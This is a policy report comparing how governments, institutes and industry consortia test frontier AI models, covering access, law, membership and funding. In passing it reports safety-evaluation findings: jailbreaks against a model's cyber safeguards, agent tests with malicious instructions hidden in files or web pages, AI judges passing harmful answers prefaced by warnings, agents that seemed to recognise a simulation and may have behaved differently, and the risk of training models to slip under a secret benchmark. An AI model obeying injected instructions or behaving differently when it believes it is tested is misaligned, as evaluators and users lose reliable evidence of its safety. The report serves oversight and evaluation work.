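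The US centre has become less open. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Independent en Español). When the centre doesn't publish news of a test, outsiders depend on its British partner or the developer for it.

Companies decide whether to release a model, regardless of what the institutes find or whether they report anything. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 after its internal safety advisory group concluded that the model's cyber safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks.

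### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order created a route to early access separate from the US centre's agreements. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead, gives NIST's director only a consulting role, and does not name the US centre.

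The process starts when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

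The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. The period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and the cut was a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could give unusual help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

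The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot base a licensing system on the order, but it does not prevent Congress from creating one.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, dated 3 August, reported that a White House official confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not, but the White House had not published it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

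The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there appears to be no later report of its release. On 9 September, Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, also asked the White House to release it.

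Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the unclassified parts. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose terms only its largest competitors have read, and the public can't tell what participation involves.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This slightly overstates the director's role, since the order gives the benchmark work to three departments, but no outsider checks the decision. The federation recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluations. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the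 order contains none.

### What a developer can withhold

When access is voluntary, a developer can supply a model so late that testers have only a few days, withhold the version with reduced safeguards, or refuse altogether. Testing can fall short even when the developer cooperates, as it did with GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave UK AISI early access and a less restricted version, and disclosed an embarrassing result. But UK AISI could not complete its check of the final safeguards because the version it received was faulty, and nothing obliged OpenAI to provide a working one before launch.

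Outside testers had run separate campaigns against OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and the final launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak verified in them. This supports the company's general claim that the safeguards had improved, but it does not establish whether UK AISI's six-hour attack would still have worked, which the institute was trying to find out.

CBS News reported that the White House framework does not require the administration or the companies to publish results, or even to disclose whether a company took part. A company could therefore decline without the public knowing, so a low number of known refusals would be weak evidence that all companies cooperate.

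Developers that take part get expert testing, sometimes informed by classified knowledge, and avoid the suspicion that a refusal would attract. The analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation may in practice become close to compulsory, because refusing could damage a company's reputation and invite national-security scrutiny. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review and called the process "productive". He also expected work with the American and British institutes to become more important. These incentives are probably strongest when public concern is high and weakest when a company is about to fall behind a competitor.

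Institutes can test some models without permission, but only after release. UK AISI and the US centre jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, so anyone can run it without asking its developer. Tests done after release come too late to delay it, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded. If a model is closed, an institute without an agreement can use only the product that customers get, with its safeguards on.

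The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves this gap open. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors may learn more about a company than a government tester does, but the company will be paying them.

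### Bills to give the US centre a legal basis

Congress has considered several proposals to put the US centre into law. In February 2026, two senators reintroduced a bill that would authorise the centre to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would have the Commerce secretary appoint the centre's director and ask the centre to lead work on standards and voluntary guidance.

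The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026.

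A statute would make it harder for a future administration to close the centre, but would not by itself require developers to submit models. The Senate bill and the June draft both rely on voluntary standards or guidance.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would impose duties on developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Cybersecurity Dive, describing legislation from the same sponsors, reports that the centre would certify these organisations and receive their audits. Developers would have to give the auditors sufficient access to company materials.

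Senator Maria Cantwell proposed broader access in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her framework, which would combine continuous testing by government and independent experts with audits before release. Developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the House package had reached the floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

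The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would come closest to making the voluntary test a condition of release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would oblige developers to open covered models to the NSA and to disclose how they had trained them, how they had tested their safety and how they planned to deploy them. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks.

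Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His bill gives the job to the NSA rather than the US centre, which has done more of this testing in public view. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. But if the government missed its deadline, they could release it anyway, so an agency with too few testers could lose its power to delay a launch.

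## How have other countries combined the two?

The European Union already has the kind of powers that Congress was still debating in November 2026. Its AI Office can demand information from companies that provide frontier models, and those that refuse risk a fine. The institutes in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada have no such powers, and neither does their Chinese counterpart. These six differ mainly in who does the testing and how companies and researchers take part.

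### Institutes with a consortium alongside

Singapore and South Korea come closest to the American arrangement. Singapore started with the consortium. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the leading members. In May 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre, a public research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The foundation publishes Moonshot, a free tool kit for testing language models, which the institute has used to run international tests. Outsiders can therefore inspect at least one of the consortium's contributions to the institute's work.

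South Korea set up an AI safety institute and a consortium together. The institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, and 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined its consortium.

Korea also has a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and places safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. The science ministry enforces it, not the institute. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

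### Coordinators, hubs and funders

Japan opened a small AI safety institute in February 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute coordinates the work of ministries and public research bodies and publishes guides to evaluation and red teaming. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines for developers.

India and China rely more on institutions they already had. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub whose partner universities and research centres carry out projects. China presented its AI Safety and Development Association abroad in February 2025. The association links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. France did something similar in early 2025, when it brought several public bodies together as its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.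 This kind of network is quick to set up because its experts already have jobs and equipment, but outsiders may not know which body is responsible for a given test.

The Chinese association has no power over developers, but the Chinese state does. Since August 2023, companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator.

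Canada's institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, pays other organisations to do much of its research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds projects that academics propose, while the National Research Council works on the government's priorities. Academics can pursue questions that officials would not have thought of, but a grant does not give them access to unreleased models.

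Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU were still members of the international network of institutes in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). India and China are not members.

The table compares the designs. For network members, the testing column draws on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which records what each institute did in the network's three published joint tests.

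| Body | Founder | Legal power over developers | Tests models itself? | How industry and civil society take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's institute (2024) | Government, at a public university | None | Yes, in all three joint tests | Companies join the AI Verify Foundation |
| Japan's institute (2024) | Government | None | Yes, in one joint test | Consultation and joint projects |
| South Korea's institute (2024) | Government, at a public research institute | None; a ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Yes, in one joint test | Companies and universities join its consortium |
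| India's institute (2025) | Government | None | Mainly through partners | Universities and research centres run projects |
| Canada's institute (2024) | Government | None | No run documented in the joint tests | Researchers apply for funding |
| China's association (2025) | Existing universities, laboratories and state-linked bodies | None; the internet regulator has its own powers | Through member bodies | Mainly through member institutions |
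| EU AI Office (2024) | European Commission | Can demand information and access; the Commission can fine | Yes, in one joint test | Comments on the code of practice; advisory bodies |

Only a few of these bodies give independent civil-society groups a clear formal way to participate. In most of them, the outside participants are companies and universities.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can request documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

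A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, about 30,000 times the Korean maximum.

The EU also used something like a consortium. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from about 1,000 companies, academics, civil-society groups and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies, whereas a developer that leaves an ordinary consortium has no such duty.

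Signatories to the code commit to some of what institutes elsewhere have to negotiate. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy nonprofit, they must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. They must also give these evaluators adequate access, which can include access to a model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

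The code lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one, or if the signatory cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Where qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could cover many models.

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. No fine against a frontier developer appears to have become public since then. An investigation could easily take longer than that, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about whether companies comply. The Act also does not require the Office to approve a model before release, though the developer may face questions afterwards.

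### An international network of institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement (2024) described them as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI. A country could take part without a finished institute. Australia announced its own only in November 2025, after joining two of the network's tests.

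After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

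The network has no authority over developers. Its most concrete work has been to have several governments test the same models.

| Joint test | Led by | Models | Languages and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages |
| Multilingual test, February 2025, with a separate cyber part | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the multilingual part | Ten languages and five kinds of harm |
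| Agent test, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking challenges |

### When a warning hides a harmful answer

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the pilot to explore methods, not to produce new safety findings. The US institute ran the 14-language benchmark and found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

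The multilingual test examined safeguards. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them on the two models. Another AI model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language then checked the marks. The human checkers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

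The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Kiswahili was not among the six, so the problem was not confined to languages with little training data. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about testing its DNA. The judge approved the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

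Some prompts were harmful in one country but not in another. Canada's reviewers found that one of the copyright prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A refusal would have counted as safe under the original marking scheme, but to a Canadian it would have been merely unhelpful. Accurate translation could not have solved this, because the countries' laws differ.

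### Comparing agents

The July 2025 test was harder to mark because the models acted as agents, using simulated tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent had to read. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

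Not all the failures in these figures involved harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use its tools properly. In a few cases an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, and it may have behaved differently as a result.

This time the institutes used two AI judges. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member.

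With errors this large, two institutes could give the same model noticeably different scores just by choosing different judges. Comparing scores between countries means little unless both institutes use the same judge or check a good share of their judges' decisions by hand.

In the cyber part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on the same hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Making the models' output more random hurt one model's performance and barely changed the other's. In one set of 79 challenges, there were 45 that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt could have given a score well above or below its usual one. Running ten attempts instead of five reduced the uncertainty only a little more.

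Seah and colleagues concluded that larger token budgets brought little benefit, because the two models gained almost nothing beyond a million tokens per attempt. That conclusion no longer held by April 2026, when GPT-5.5 was still improving at 50 million tokens in UK AISI's tests. Institutes that agree on a common token budget will have to recheck it with each generation of models.

The published record contains no further joint tests after July 2025. The network has turned to guidance, and now works much like a consortium whose members are governments. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed, including that evaluators should state their objectives, make their methods repeatable and report uncertainty. Members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could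 lead to real harm. Their first best-practice document followed in July, with advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability.

### How far the United States takes part

The United States has moved from running joint tests to shaping their methods. It helped lead the 2024 pilot. In the multilingual exercise, its only recorded role was to comment on the cyber analysis. It did not take part in the agent test, although the cyber testers used software that the US centre had written.

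The US centre is still part of the network. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and the best-practice document of July 2026 builds on NIST's guidance for evaluators. The centre also still works with individual partners. For example, it assessed Kimi K3 with UK AISI.

The American government has its own reasons for staying. NIST says the centre takes part to promote practices that support innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also says the centre's current mandate includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. An administration with these aims is much more likely to accept a shared method of measurement than a shared limit on what American developers may release.

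### Does legal power matter more than the type of body?

Singapore, Japan and Canada differ widely in who convenes companies and who tests models, but in all three a developer can withhold an unreleased model without breaking any rule on testing. Only the EU has set a large penalty for refusing a request from the body that oversees frontier models. Although Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, for example, the Commission can still demand information from it about a model it offers in the EU.

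However, an agency can have legal power without the skill to use it. Singapore's institute has no authority over developers, but it helped lead all three joint tests and ran models in each. The EU AI Office ran models in one, and there is no record of it helping to design any of them. UK AISI was testing frontier models by agreement well before the Commission could fine anyone. A cooperating developer may also give testers help that is hard to demand, such as an engineer's assistance when a test breaks. A company under legal compulsion may hand over only what the request specifies.

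The comparison is also complicated by a difference other than law, which is that the EU can threaten to shut developers out of a very large market. South Korea has a law too, but its maximum fine is negligible for a frontier developer. China's regulator has strong powers, but they reach a foreign developer only if it wants to serve the Chinese public. The sizes of the penalty and the market probably matter as much as whether a statute exists.

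Legal power probably affects access to models more than the choice between a consortium and an institute does, because neither can do much if a developer refuses. So far, the evidence for this comes mostly from what the AI Act permits, and very little comes from how the Commission has used it. The joint exercises suggest that legal power matters less for the quality of testing, since the institutes that led them had staff and tools ready but could not compel developers to cooperate.

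## Who belongs to each, and who is left out?

Companies make up about half of the NIST consortium, the whole of the Frontier Model Forum and less than a fifth of Partnership on AI. Government institutes have no members, so a group that wants influence cannot get it by joining. The institutes decide which developers to approach and which outsiders to consult.

### Counting the NIST consortium

When the consortium launched in February 2024, NIST published a list of 225 entries, one of them a duplicate. That December it had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. NIST's announcement of May 2026 said more than 280, but the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has only 190 entries. NIST does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that existing members had to sign an amended contract, and NIST may have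 dropped those that had not yet signed. The figure of 280 therefore probably describes the consortium before its relaunch better than it describes the current membership.

The table sorts every entry on the two lists by type of organisation. Law firms and consultancies count as companies, and university research centres count as academic. The "other nonprofits" include research contractors such as RAND and MITRE as well as campaigning groups. Some organisations are hard to classify, so the figures are approximate.

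| Type | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 120 (53%) | 100 (53%) |
| Trade bodies | 11 (5%) | 11 (6%) |
| Universities and academic centres | 38 (17%) | 44 (23%) |
| Other nonprofits | 53 (24%) | 33 (17%) |
| Public bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total entries | 225 | 190 |

The 2026 figure for academic members is slightly too high because three universities appear twice. Even so, the ratio of universities to nonprofits among the non-commercial members has risen.

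The share of companies has stayed stable, but many of the members have changed. About 90 of the launch entries, or two in five, are missing from the 2026 list. They include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society, the Latino civil-rights organisation UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference's centre for civil rights and technology. Bank of America, Pfizer and Visa are also missing, as are AMD and AIandYou, whose leaders both praised the consortium at its launch. The pattern therefore does not clearly show a purge of the administration's critics, and some of these organisations may simply not have returned the paperwork.

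The newer members include Boeing, General Dynamics Information Technology, Lockheed Martin and RTX, which join Northrop Grumman, a member since the launch. Some may have joined during 2024, before the change of administration, so their presence does not prove that NIST sought out defence contractors.

There are far fewer civil society groups than the table's nonprofit row suggests, if the term covers only groups that work mainly on rights, labour or the interests of a particular community. The launch list had about ten. The 2026 list has six, about 3% of its entries: Black in AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Hispanic Tech and Telecommunications Partnership, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and the World Privacy Forum. Several other nonprofits, such as METR and the Center for AI Safety, also have no product to sell, but they contribute technical research and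 do not represent a constituency.

The consortium does better at including developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) are all members. But it meets only part of the membership test, because the test also requires terms that cover a developer's most capable systems, and the consortium lets members choose what to contribute.

Not everyone who wanted to join the consortium got in. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest for the first intake, nearly three times the number of entries on the launch list. The consortium then closed to new applicants. NIST expected to reopen it in 2025 but did not call for new members until May 2026.

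### Six companies, or 142 partners

The Frontier Model Forum's only members are six companies, each with one seat on the board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the directors' job titles, most of which are in policy or public affairs. OpenAI's director, for instance, is its head of national security policy. The Forum also invited external biosafety experts to working-group meetings every two months, and these discussions informed three of its papers. But the experts attend as guests, and the companies decide what the Forum publishes.

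Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* gave a total of 142 partners in June 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 141 partners and funders, of which about 25 are companies. The others include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF, the BBC and United for Respect, a group that campaigns for retail workers. The board is also mixed. Partnership on AI announced one round of appointments that included people from the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria, Microsoft and Capital One.

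The partnership lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but not Anthropic or xAI. A consensus among all its members would therefore still leave out two of the companies whose models matter most.

### Being listed and having influence

Joining the consortium costs little, but taking part requires staff time that NIST does not pay for. Civic Hacker, a small software company, promised personnel, software, prototypes and memos when it joined, according to the launch statements that NIST collected. A large developer can easily assign a specialist to each of the six task groups. A charity with five employees might have the staff for only one, and its representative would have to give up other work to read the drafts.

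The expertise NIST asks for also favours some members. Its list includes security vulnerabilities, system design, psychometrics, economic analysis and workforce skills, but not experience of being subject to an automated decision. A tenants' group may know a great deal about how a screening system fails, yet find it hard to describe that knowledge as a technical capability.

Members have little control over the agenda, but a large company that dislikes it has other ways to reach officials. Microsoft, for example, has a testing agreement with the US centre and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. A small nonprofit may have only its seat in a task group.

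NIST's limits on public statements also affect advocacy groups more than companies, which rarely need the press to get an agency's attention. NIST promised in its FAQs for the original consortium that the work would be "open and transparent". Under the amended contract, NIST will "take appropriate action" against members whose statements go beyond the approved wording.

### Why Access Now left Partnership on AI

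The best-documented dispute over influence in an AI consortium took place at Partnership on AI, where companies were in the minority. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it wanted to help create and enforce ways of holding organisations accountable for harm to human rights. It also warned that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

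Access Now resigned from the partnership on 13 October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had seen no sign that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected to the partnership's publications. Access Now wanted human-rights impact assessments and firm prohibitions, including a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and it concluded that a body with such divided members would never adopt these positions.

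Terah Lyons, then the partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes time and that the partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to a deepfake detection challenge that included Facebook and Microsoft, and to work on fairness that she believed had influenced companies, which she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said that the partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect and was not always best placed to take a stance.

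More than half of the partnership's 100 or so members at the time were nonprofits. Its members included the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans on facial recognition, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The nonprofit majority did not give civil society control, because the partnership worked by consensus and that consensus had to include the companies most affected.

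The partnership took a firm position against using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, but supporting a ban on facial recognition would have required some of its most important members to condemn their own products.

Lyons had a fair point about the ban, since no organisation that includes both vendors and abolitionists is likely to endorse one. Her answer to the complaint about consultation was weaker, because companies could have consulted civil society regularly without agreeing to any ban, and she offered little that an outsider could check.

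Other rights groups stayed at least for a while, and the ACLU is still on the partnership's list. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but do not appear in the 2025 report. They may have left for reasons unrelated to Access Now's.

### How institutes hear outsiders

Government institutes get outside advice in other ways. They publish drafts for comment, as NIST did with its outline of a testing standard. Canada's institute pays academics to pursue their own questions, and the US centre has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. UK AISI publishes Inspect, the software it built to run evaluations, so that others can use it and point out faults. The Korean institute has gone further by joining Partnership on AI as one of its many partners.

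A consultation is in some ways more open than a consortium. Anyone can respond without passing a screening or signing a contract, and can publish the response the same day. But the institute can ignore the response, while someone in a task group can at least argue with the person writing the draft.

Grants and open-source tools mainly reach people who already do technical work. A university laboratory can rerun a published test and show that the scoring is wrong. A nurse or a call-centre worker may have a better idea of what the test should have measured, but seldom has a way to tell the institute. Taking part in an institute's trial does not solve this, because participants supply data and do not help choose the question.

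### Those with little voice in either model

Even Partnership on AI, the broadest of the three consortia, admits in its 2025 report that "people impacted by AI are left out of critical conversations". Including organisations that represent affected people is a partial remedy, but an organisation that speaks for millions of people still has one seat, the same as a software start-up.

The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, was a provisional member of NIST's consortium at its launch, but the October 2026 member list contains no union body. Partnership on AI, by contrast, appointed Christina Colclough to its board in 2025 and cited workers' rights among the expertise that its new directors brought.

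Smaller and poorer countries also have little representation. The NIST consortium's foreign members include the University of Genoa and the Indian company Infosys, but none appears to be based in Africa or Latin America. The international network of institutes began with one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. Partnership on AI represents these regions somewhat better, and its partners include Code for Africa and Data Privacy Brazil.

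The Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI publish the weights of their models for anyone to run. All four of these open-weight developers were on NIST's launch list, but none is on the current one. Google, IBM and Meta remain and have also released open-weight models, but they have other products and interests. The consortium has no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models.

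Guidance written without open-weight developers may depend on measures they cannot take and include little about the testing they could do before release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use and repair a safeguard after release, but an open-weight developer cannot do either for downloaded copies.

### Breadth against speed, and against secrecy

A larger membership brings more knowledge and more objections, and both take time to handle. The NIST consortium's members did not all meet in person until December 2024, ten months after the launch. At that meeting they heard about a voluntary template for reporting risks, approaches to measuring chemical and biological misuse, and the difficulty of protecting models from abuse. Much of this work was still at the stage of findings and next steps. The group's size was probably not the only cause of the slow pace, since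 NIST was building its institute at the same time.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to move much faster in the autumn of 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they wanted to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Three founders can agree on a draft in weeks, but they may then spend much longer persuading others to accept standards those others didn't help write, and so may lose some of the time they saved.

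The need for secrecy is a stronger argument for keeping the group small. Nemesys Insights used a grant from the AI Safety Fund to create about 1,000 prompts that test whether a model could help someone use bacteria as a weapon. At the end of 2025, the dataset was still awaiting a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous. Sending such prompts to 190 organisations would be reckless. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: some for the public, some for trusted experts and some for the company alone. This is a sensible compromise, though the preliminary version reflects the thinking of the companies that hold the results.

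A closed group can also protect its members' business. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, relaying a Bloomberg report of April 2026, described how Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used the Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models through distillation. OpenAI had warned the US administration about DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Sharing this information may improve safety, but it also helps the three competitors defend their prices against cheaper products, and none of them has a reason to object.

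The danger of releasing information justifies limiting some tasks to a small group, but not the whole programme. A wide membership can help decide which harms to test for and what counts as a failure without seeing a dangerous prompt. Yet NIST shares the full list of the consortium's activities only with members, even though much of the work concerns documentation templates and draft standards that would not help an attacker.

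## Which has the technical capacity to judge a frontier model?

A developer's own staff usually know its model best, but they are judging their employer's product. Among outside bodies, UK AISI has shown the most ability to find things out for itself. The US centre has respected specialists, but far fewer. The NIST consortium and the Frontier Model Forum can draw on a great deal of expertise, but neither has a public record of testing unreleased models itself.

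Judging a frontier model takes skilled staff, money, computing power and access to the model. Classified knowledge also helps when testing for weapons and cyber-attack risks.

| | UK AISI | US centre | NIST consortium | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's (July 2026) | Small team; plan to move three senior officials to the White House (October 2026) | Employees of its members, with 190 entries on the list (October 2026) | Own staff, plus experts at six companies (June 2026) |
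| Money | £66m in 2025/26; £60m planned for 2026/27 | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026, plus about $5m from a loan | Members cover their own costs (July 2026) | Member funding; its research fund began with over $10m (late 2023) |
| Computing power | Public supercomputer opened in July 2025; institute's share not stated | Senate bill would add testbeds with national laboratories (February 2026) | Whatever members offer (July 2026) | Each company's own (June 2026) |
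| Access to models | More than 30 models tested (December 2025) | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | None through membership (July 2026) | Companies share selected findings (since March 2025) |
| Classified knowledge | Works with Britain's cyber security agency (July 2026) | Can test in classified environments (May 2026) | None through ordinary membership (July 2026) | No known access of its own (November 2026) |

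The two access totals are not comparable because one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and a model can be evaluated more than once.

### An eightfold gap in funding

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Official figures support that ratio. DSIT (2025), the British department that runs UK AISI, planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound) in each of the following four years.

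The congressional statement explaining the 2026 budget gives the American centre "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. A letter from House members, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), has the same figure and counts it as part of the $55 million for NIST's AI research. The centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

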